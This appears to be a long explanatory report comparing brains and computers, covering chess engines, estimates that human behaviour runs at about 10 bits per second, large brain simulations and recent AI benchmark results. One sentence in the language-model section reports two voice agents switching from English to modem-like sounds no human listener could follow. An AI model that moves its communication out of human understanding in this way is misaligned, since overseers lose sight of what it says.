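But the amount of arithmetic doesn't reliably predict the winner either. When AlphaZero had a thirtieth of Stockfish's time, it still did about 13 times as much arithmetic, and it lost. Among networks that play without search, Monroe and Chalmers's smallest used an eighth of the operations of AlphaZero's and played better. Their largest, choosing a move from a single evaluation, was slightly stronger than the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues and used about a thirtieth of the operations. Monroe and Chalmers attribute much of this advantage to a design that lets the network learn how each pair of squares is related. A bishop can cross the whole board in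 one move, so a distant square on its diagonal may matter more than the square next to it. The networks also learned from different data, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

Stockfish and AlphaZero could not have played their match on equal hardware, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero's network would run slowly on ordinary processor cores.

### The strongest programs now

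Stockfish has changed a great deal since it lost to AlphaZero. Like other top programs, it still combines alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, according to *Learning to Play*. But Monroe and Chalmers explain that in most modern programs this function is now a kind of neural network that takes little computation to update. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting again, and it can still search a very large number of positions. Leela still uses larger networks and searches fewer positions.

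No person can compete with either program. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2882, in 2014, and rating lists for chess programs put the best ones several hundred points above that. The human and program scales don't match exactly, because programs now play almost entirely against each other. If the scales did match, a gap of 600 points would give the person an expected score of 3%, or about six draws and 94 losses in 100 games.

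Even so, a huge search can't always make up for a mistaken evaluation. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, using one of their networks, was losing to Stockfish but set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish estimated its advantage at seven pawns, and its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. A score of three normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. The largest network that Monroe and Chalmers trained put the chance of a draw at 76% without any search, and the game was drawn.

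## The measurement of human behaviour at ten bits per second

Counting positions only works for chess, so we need a unit that fits any behaviour to compare typing, solving puzzles and memorising cards. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, chose Shannon's bit. In the journal *Neuron* in December 2024, they estimated that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. They ran no new experiments. In Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng said she doubted the figure at first and went through about a century of published measurements to check it.

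### From behaviour to bits

In the game Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the thing another player has in mind among 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. The player takes a few seconds to think of it, and 20 bits in a few seconds is 10 bits per second or less.

The general measure starts from entropy, the uncertainty about what a person will do next. If the possible actions have probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 2 bits for four equally likely actions. We then subtract the uncertainty that remains once we know what the task requires. Suppose one of four lamps lights up at random and a woman has to press the matching key. If she always presses the right key, anyone who sees the lamp can predict the key, so each press carries the full 2 bits. If she presses keys at random, seeing the lamp doesn't help predict the key, so her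 presses carry no information, however fast she makes them.

The measure needs a task to determine which differences in behaviour matter. Holding a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds produces the same letter, so for a typist these are the same action. Without a task, we would find more bits the more finely we measured the movement. Zheng and Meister therefore give no figure for dancing or dreaming.

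The main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two five-character words each second. Ten random letters would carry 47 bits, because each carries log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. English is much more predictable, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about 1 bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text. The typist's rate is therefore 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister described this as a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters each second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down drastically when copying random letters. Most people also type more slowly than this typist. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

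To test whether finger speed limits the rate, Zheng and Meister separated looking from moving by using blindfolded cube solving, in which competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes 65 bits. (Their preprint gives 10¹⁶, evidently a slip, since that would be only 55 bits.) In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second, and then solved it in 7.3 seconds. If his hands had been the main limit, he would have spent far longer moving than looking.

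Memory contests give similar rates. A deck of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. The 2018 record holder studied a shuffled deck for 12.74 seconds, taking in 17.7 bits per second, and recalled it correctly after a five-minute wait. The record for binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

### How constant is the rate?

The table lists the measurements that Zheng and Meister collected.

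| Activity | Time scale | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | minutes | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | minutes | about 7 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | minutes | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
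| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | minutes | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | under a minute | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | half a second | 30–50 |

The highest rate is ten times the lowest, and reading and speech are well above 10 bits per second. Part of the spread comes from how the rates were calculated. Listening and speech involve nearly the same activity, but their figures differ by a factor of three. The figure for listening assumes narration at 160 words a minute, with 1 bit of information per character. The figure for speech comes from a separate study that ignored much of the redundancy in language, so the true rate is lower.

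Counted at the same 1 bit per character, reading is three to four times faster than typing. The eye rests on a point for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters each time, or 28 to 45 letters per second. This is the speed of a fast reader, 340 words a minute or more. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, put the usual speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 20 bits per second.

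The published Tetris figure of 7 bits per second looks too low. A T-shaped piece has up to 36 possible placements, so choosing one takes at most 5.2 bits. Top players place three or four pieces per second, which gives an upper limit of 16 to 21 bits per second. The published figure seems to come from multiplying 36 by the number of pieces per second before taking the logarithm.

The object-recognition figure covers only a very short burst, and nobody demonstrated that people could keep up that rate. In 1956 a researcher showed 50 people frames of 16 drawings for half a second, and most could name two of the drawings. If each name is a choice from 1,000 common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second.

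Other experiments count against a fixed rate. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated that cognitive control has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) counted only the information people used to correct their errors, and found that amount rose with the difficulty of the task. Ten bits per second is a reasonable order of magnitude for sustained, deliberate behaviour, but the rate varies with the task.

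### What the senses take in

The senses take in far more than ten bits per second. In daylight we see mainly with cones, light-sensitive cells whose voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise. Each cone can therefore signal about 100 distinct levels, or 6.6 bits. Its voltage can follow changes of up to 20 cycles per second, which allows 40 independent readings per second, or roughly 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye together produce 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this down to a billion and divide it by the ten bits per second of behaviour, which gives a ratio of about 100 million.

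The factor is smaller if we measure further along the pathway. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. At 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike, it could carry 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of 10 million, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. *Vision* (2025), a paper on the limits of attention, puts the flow from the retina at about a megabyte per second, of which people recognise about 40 bits. On those figures the ratio is 200,000 to 1.

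The comparison also corrects for predictability in typing but not in vision. Each typed letter counts as 1 bit instead of 4.7 because English is predictable. Scenes are predictable too, since neighbouring points usually look alike and change little from one moment to the next, but the figure of 1.6 billion is calculated as if every cone were independent and working at full capacity. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that neurons rarely work at capacity. A fairer ratio would be smaller, though almost certainly still enormous.

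### Why so slow?

Zheng and Meister argue that the brain doesn't need its large number of neurons to average out noise. A typical neuron transmits about 2 bits per spike, so even a cell in the cortex that fires only a few times a second carries about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person puts out. The extra neurons aren't spare copies either, because a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person to part of the scene, which would not happen if other cells could take over.

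Psychologists often describe an attentional bottleneck, a central resource that different tasks have to share. People seem to work this way. When two tasks compete, the second is delayed, and at a party we can follow only one conversation at a time. Mental calculators and chess grandmasters also work through their steps one at a time. But nobody has identified the resource, and it can hardly be neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many experimental findings about simple decisions. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons. A fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, has 5,000 times as many.

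Evolution may explain why thought is serial. Early animals probably used their nervous systems to steer towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. If thinking developed from steering, it may have inherited this limit. Zheng and Meister find this plausible but point out that it doesn't explain how the brain's circuits produce the limit today.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* tentatively suggests that the brain needs so many neurons to switch between small tasks. A driver glances from the road to the mirror to the speedometer and needs different information from each, and making tea involves about 45 short subtasks. Rerouting information every few tenths of a second might take a great deal of circuitry. Few experiments address this, because researchers usually have people or animals repeat one simple task. The suggestion would explain the number of neurons but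 not why we can't think several thoughts at once. Even 1,000 parallel thoughts, an example Meister gave to *Scientific American*, would leave a 100,000-fold gap between the information rates of the senses and behaviour.

### How much a person can remember

Zheng and Meister also use the rate to estimate how much information a brain acquires in a lifetime. They first calculate how much it could store. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and if the strength of each can take about 32 distinguishable values, each can store 5 bits. Together they can store 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes (trillion bytes), which Zheng and Meister round to 50. This is an upper bound, because it assumes every combination of strengths would make a working brain.

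A century contains about 3.2 billion seconds. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, since it has 3 billion bases and it takes 2 bits to record which of four kinds each base is. The total is under 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of the capacity of the synapses.

The lifetime figure depends on the estimate of 10 bits per second. At the fastest reading rate, 45 bits per second, it would be 18 gigabytes, still far less than 50 terabytes. Photographic memory would raise it further, but the evidence for such memory is poor. In 1970 researchers reported that one person could remember a pattern of 10,000 random dots after viewing it for two minutes, a rate of about 80 bits per second, but no supporting reports have appeared since.

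A more serious possibility is that the senses shape the brain without our noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The orientations of the lines the kittens saw spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly rewired to match. Even a perfect adjustment would require only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example shows that simple statistics of a scene contain little information. It is much weaker evidence about richer unconscious learning, such as learning to balance on a bicycle.

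Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, questions whether memory capacity should be estimated by counting synapses. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the tiny spines that mark synaptic connections are replaced after about two weeks, yet memories can last a lifetime. Cook proposes that gene activity inside the cell stores long-term memories, which would mean that the 50-terabyte estimate, based on synapses, does not measure long-term memory capacity. He presents part of this proposal as speculation.

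### The movements left out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised the main objection. He told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

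The size of the omission is hard to estimate. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the question, roughly estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and are recorded 10 times a second. This assumes that every posture is equally likely and unrelated to the one before, as the 47 bits for random letters did for letters. Real joints move smoothly and often together, so the true figure must be lower, but it could easily exceed 10 bits per second.

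Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* why the measure leaves such movements out. When an expert turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the fingers move into position, the grip tightens, and touch and sight correct the motion. All of this carries out a single choice, which face to turn, and the measure counts only that choice. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which makes the choices. Sauerbrei's objection therefore succeeds against their broadest claim, that human behaviour in general runs at 10 bits per second, but not against the narrower claim about deliberate choices.

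Some people suspect that we think much faster than our bodies can express. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Existing implants can't show who is right, because they are still slower than a good typist. One that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one that decodes attempted speech reaches 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. Jiang expects diminishing returns from faster implants but notes that all the behavioural estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so the speed of any inner stream of thought is still unknown.

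### A language model in the same unit

We can also measure a language model's output in bits per second. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and a token averages four characters of English. At 1 bit per character, that is 400 bits per second, or 40 times the typist's rate. If the same system ran 1,000 conversations at once, it would produce 400,000 bits per second, though each reader would still receive only 400.

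Machines don't have to communicate in English. Xie and Alanwar describe an early 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents began talking in English, confirmed that they were both AIs, and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

These rates don't measure how much computation goes into each bit. The Qwen model discussed earlier does about 44 billion FLOPs per token, or 11 billion per bit by this count. Estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s likewise concern the work done inside it, which an output of 10 bits per second doesn't limit.

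These figures also don't measure the quality of the output. If we count each character of English as 1 bit, a false paragraph scores the same as a true one of equal length. A stricter count would subtract errors, as in the lamp example, but that requires a known right answer, which an essay or a business plan usually doesn't have.

The bit rate also doesn't measure how difficult a task is. Two random eight-digit numbers contain about 53 bits, and their product can't contain more, because the two numbers determine it. Aaryan Shukla, the record holder, needs 15.5 seconds for each product, so his rate is at most 3.4 bits per second. Someone who copied the 16 digits of the two numbers in five seconds would reach 10.6 bits per second.

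A higher bit rate can go with worse performance, so Zheng and Meister's measurements do not support their claim that machines will clearly excel at every task people now do simply because computing power doubles every two years. Choosing among 30 legal chess moves takes about 5 bits. At three minutes per move, Kasparov and Deep Blue each produced about 0.03 bits per second, even though Deep Blue examined perhaps 100 million times as many positions. A beginner who plays any legal move within five seconds produces about 1 bit per second, more than 30 times the rate of either.

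## Simulating brains on supercomputers

Another way to compare a computer with a brain is to have the computer simulate the brain cell by cell, and time it. In 2013, the K computer in Japan took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network much smaller than a human brain. Whether this means the brain is thousands of times faster than the computer depends on what the computer was doing during those 40 minutes.

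### How a simulation runs

A spiking simulation keeps track of model neurons and the spikes they send each other. A common simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, represents each cell by its voltage V, which drifts back towards a resting value between arriving spikes. The program advances time in small steps, often a tenth of a millisecond, and at each step it calculates

new V = V − (Δt/τ)(V − V_rest) + pushes from arriving spikes

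where Δt is the length of the step and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back. Suppose the resting voltage is −65 millivolts, τ is 10 milliseconds and the cell is at −55. In one step it loses a hundredth of its 10-millivolt excess, or 0.1 millivolts. If arriving spikes add 0.4, it ends the step at −54.7. When it reaches a threshold, say −50, the program sends out a spike and resets the voltage.

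This arithmetic takes little computing time on a supercomputer. At five operations per update and 10,000 updates per simulated second, 86 billion neurons need 4.3 × 10¹⁵ operations for each simulated second. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer described earlier, could do that in about two thousandths of a second at its Linpack speed. If updating cells were the only work, it could simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain 500 times faster than real time.

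Simulations spend most of their time handling spikes. Each spike has to reach thousands of other cells, many of them on other processors. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this traffic as the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation on LineShine that split a network the size of the human brain among 294,912 copies of the program. Each copy had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The messages averaged 357 bytes, but LineShine's links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

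The team's solution relies on the time spikes take to travel along real nerve fibres. In their model the average delay is 76 steps, so the program can bundle messages going the same way and send them while it calculates the steps in between. It ran 59% to 262% faster than a version that used standard communication routines.

When a spike arrives, the processor finds the synapse in memory, reads its strength and adds it to the target cell's input. As in the HPCG benchmark, the processor does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so it runs at a similarly small fraction of its peak speed. Feng and colleagues' program sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used.

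Memory capacity also limits these simulations. The K computer's program used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons, which push other cells towards firing. At that rate, the roughly 50 million synapses of a fruit fly's brain would take up 1.2 gigabytes, and the 100 trillion of a human brain 2.4 petabytes. Feng and colleagues found a way to avoid storing most of this data. A random-number generator chooses the connections, and the program can recreate a cell's connections whenever the cell fires by restarting the generator from the same point. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22%. But the method works only if the synapses never change, so a network that relies on it can't learn.

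Adding processors helps only up to a point, because each step of the simulation depends on the one before it. If each step represents 100 microseconds of brain activity, the machine must finish it in 100 microseconds to keep up with a living brain. That is enough time for about 93 hops across LineShine's network. When Feng and colleagues doubled the number of processors simulating a half-size brain, the speed-up fell from 93% to 71% of the ideal, because the calculation no longer took long enough to hide the communication time.

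### The largest runs

The table gives four landmark simulations. The slowdown is the running time divided by the simulated time.

| Network | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | at most 32 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 32 graphics chips | 4.1 million | 24 billion | about 15 |
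| Network of human-brain size, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported |

The 2013 run tested the software and the machine. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) explains that the cells were connected at random and that nobody expected to learn anything new about the brain from it. Markus Diesmann, who led the team, predicted that exascale computers (reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) would be able to simulate a whole human brain at the level of single cells and synapses. He hoped such machines would arrive within ten years.

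The mouse simulation was far smaller but much more realistic. It covered 86 brain regions and used measured properties of mouse cells and connections, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron was modeled as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. He said that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, and that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

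These slowdowns can't be used to rank the machines because the simulated networks were so different. Fugaku is a much faster computer than K, but its network had 1/400 as many synapses and far more complicated cells.

Diesmann also worked on the macaque simulation with Golosio and colleagues. Their largest run used a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips. From its memory use, they estimate that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as the human cortex. The paper only extrapolates to that size, although Futurism reported that the team had shown such a network could run on JUPITER. In *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, Maruccia (2026) lists JUPITER fifth in the world, with a Linpack score of 1.000 exaFLOP/s.

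LineShine's run did reach the size of the human brain, using simple integrate-and-fire neurons. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each block and how strongly the blocks connect. Scans can't show individual synapses, so the program drew those at random. The calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't give the length of brain activity simulated, so readers can't calculate the slowdown. The team compared the firing of 5,638 cells under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings and found steadier activity in the normal network. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans.

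Diesmann was therefore roughly right about the size of network that exascale computers could handle, but a network of that size may not behave like a brain. Arkhipov made the same point about his own work, telling GeekWire that a whole macaque brain might fit on Fugaku, but that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

### How much detail is enough?

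*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

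*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford, estimates the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. A network of simple spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A model that divides each neuron into compartments and includes its ion channels would need about 10²², and adding the cells' chemistry would raise that to 10²⁵. Tracking individual molecules would need about 10⁴³. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computing power.

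The mouse simulation allows a rough check on the second of these figures. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that the simulation ran at 7.31 petaFLOP/s. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to compute, so each of the nine million neurons required about 26 billion FLOPs per simulated second. At that rate, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in real time would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is a fifth of the roadmap's figure and about 800 times LineShine's theoretical peak. The estimate is crude because human neurons tend to be larger and have more synapses than mouse neurons.

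Nobody knows which level of detail is needed. Testing this properly would mean removing a detail from an accurate model and seeing whether its behaviour changes, but no accurate model exists. Researchers can instead compare a model with recordings from a real brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. With so little data, many different settings of a model can fit equally well, so a model that leaves out something important may still match the recordings because its other settings compensate.

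Simulations may leave out many features of the brain that matter. The mouse simulation had no neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of cells respond), and its synapses didn't change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues also list glial cells (which surround and support neurons), direct electrical contacts between cells, and particular proteins. If some of these matter, an emulation could require orders of magnitude more computation.

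### When speed isn't the obstacle

Small brains remain hard to simulate, even though computing speed is no longer the main problem. A single graphics chip can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system that ran a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. For mammal-sized brains, Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware limits are memory and the connections between processors, ahead of processing power. They consider the shortage of data more fundamental than either.

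The clearest case is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, and any laptop can update 302 model neurons faster than real time. Yet forty years after the map appeared, models of the worm reproduce only some of its behaviour. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one of the most advanced, BAAIWorm, which joins a detailed model of the circuit for sensing and movement to a simulated body and surroundings. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a live one does, but Zanichelli and colleagues still list a validated emulation of the worm among the field's goals.

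A map of the brain's wiring is not enough to simulate it, because the map shows which cells touch but little about what the contacts do. The electron microscope images behind such maps reveal few of the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Researchers have to infer these properties from other experiments or adjust them until the model behaves sensibly.

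Speed does matter for that adjustment, because fitting a model means running it again and again with different settings. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* calls large spiking models poorly suited to this because each run takes so much computation. Slow processes such as learning are also hard to study, since simulating a year at the mouse simulation's speed would take up to 32 years.

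More data might not be enough either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in early home computers and games consoles, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a brain. Engineers also know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results.

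They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. They disabled transistors one at a time, similar to how researchers study the effects of brain damage, and found some that stopped Donkey Kong from starting but didn't affect the other games. No part of the chip is devoted to any game, so a neuroscientist who called these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken. Each transistor does something simple, such as helping to add two binary digits, that one program needs in order to start and another doesn't. Other transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but had no special role in producing it. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that looked rather like brain waves. None of these results showed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

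The result shows that these methods can produce tidy, publishable patterns from complete data without explaining how a system works. It doesn't prove that they fail on brains, because a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Losing one transistor can crash a chip, while a brain loses neurons all the time and keeps working. Neuroscientists also usually design experiments around a hypothesis instead of running every available analysis.

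Jonas and Kording's simulated chip played all three games correctly, although their analysis never explained how. A copy can work without anyone understanding it if it is built from a full wiring diagram and an accurate rule for each part. Neuroscientists lack accurate rules for the parts even in the worm, so they need some understanding to fill the gaps.

### What a slow simulation measures

The same chip shows why a simulation's slowdown is a bad guide to the speed of the thing being simulated. Jonas and Kording's simulation ran at about 1,000 clock ticks per second, while the original chip ran at more than a million. Their computer was much faster than the 1975 chip, but the simulation took about a thousand times as long because it had to work out the state of every transistor at every tick. Programs that run old games on a laptop copy the effect of each instruction and ignore the transistors,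 so they easily run at full speed.

Brain simulations carry the same kind of overhead. A perfect simulation of Aaryan Shukla's brain that ran 32 times slower than real time would take more than eight minutes to do a multiplication he does in 15.5 seconds, although the same machine can multiply the numbers directly almost at once. Imitation is also slow in the other direction, since Shukla would need about 30 million years to work through one second of a LineShine processor's calculations.

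A complete and accurate simulation would still give an upper limit on the computing power needed for the brain's tasks, because it could do whatever the brain does. That limit might be far higher than the minimum needed. Carlsmith's main range for the computing power that would match the brain's task performance is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while the mouse simulation scaled up to human size comes to about 2 × 10²¹, at least 20,000 times as much. We do not yet have even this rough limit, because none of the four networks in the table has been shown to do anything a person would recognise as a task.

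## Current AI systems on tasks that need general thinking

Today's AI systems don't imitate the brain cell by cell, so we compare them with people by giving both the same tasks. The result depends on whether we compare a system with the average person, the best specialist in a field, or everything people can do between them. At the end of 2026, AI systems beat the average person on many computer tasks, and they beat the best specialists at chess and in some kinds of mathematics. No system can do everything people do, and one that beats specialists at some tasks may still do worse than the average person at others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, but it failed all 11 times when researchers had it use robots to insert a plug.

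### Three tasks from 2020

When Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in 2020, he gave three examples of tasks the brain can perform. One was to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another was to take a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, review it as well as an average reviewer would. The last was to get a perfect score, in six hours, on new problems from the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest for university students.

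The software task is the easiest to check, because anyone can run the code. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has developed a measure called the time horizon from tasks of this kind. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI system attempt them. Longer tasks have lower success rates, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system an even chance of success. In a simple form, the curve is

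success rate = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and h is the 50% horizon. On this curve, a system with a horizon of 16 hours completes 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only four hours. METR fits the steepness for each system, so the real gap between the two horizons varies.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-4, released in 2023, a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, released in 2025, one of about three and a half hours. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

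These hours are a person's working time, and the machine may need far less. The tasks also have clear goals and results that a program can usually check, which many real jobs lack. But the best systems can probably solve most problems like Carlsmith's software problem, which also has a clear goal and takes a person an hour, far less than 16 hours.

The evidence on referee reports is less direct. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own using software tools, write research papers and send them to AI reviewers. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and human experts later rejected the papers too. The AI reviewers also found many of the same faults as the experts, which is better evidence than the matching rejections because a reviewer that rejected everything would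 also have been right about these papers. The papers were about AI, so the study provides little evidence about reviewing across the range of subjects that *Nature* covers.

An average reviewer may not be a demanding standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Carlsmith remarked that, depending on one's opinion of peer review, it was debatable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already do the task.

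The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, in which the best student scored 90. The model's score was just short of perfect, and the problems were nearly a year old, whereas Carlsmith asked for new ones.

Models have since improved a great deal on harder problems. When the institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level math problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems. The Next Web (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, or all but one of the 43. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer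 be used to distinguish between the best systems.

A program can check the answers to FrontierMath problems, whereas Putnam markers read the whole proof. A system can sometimes reach a right answer through an argument with gaps, so even 100% on FrontierMath wouldn't guarantee a perfect Putnam score. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. The best current systems could probably get a perfect Putnam score.

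### Games without instructions

Carlsmith's three tasks all draw on knowledge that a system could pick up from its training text. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test what a system can learn for itself. In its small turn-based games, the player gets no instructions and has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. None of the games requires language or specialist knowledge.

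ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle-solving ability. It paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed. Between them, they solved every game. ARC Prize then set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this leaves out everyone who failed the level, the baseline is somewhat higher than the average person's performance.

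An AI system's score depends on what it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which describes the plans for the test, treats the number of actions as a measure of how efficiently a player learns. A program that tries every possible move might eventually finish a level but would get little credit.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test of the same name, reports that leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The best of them scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

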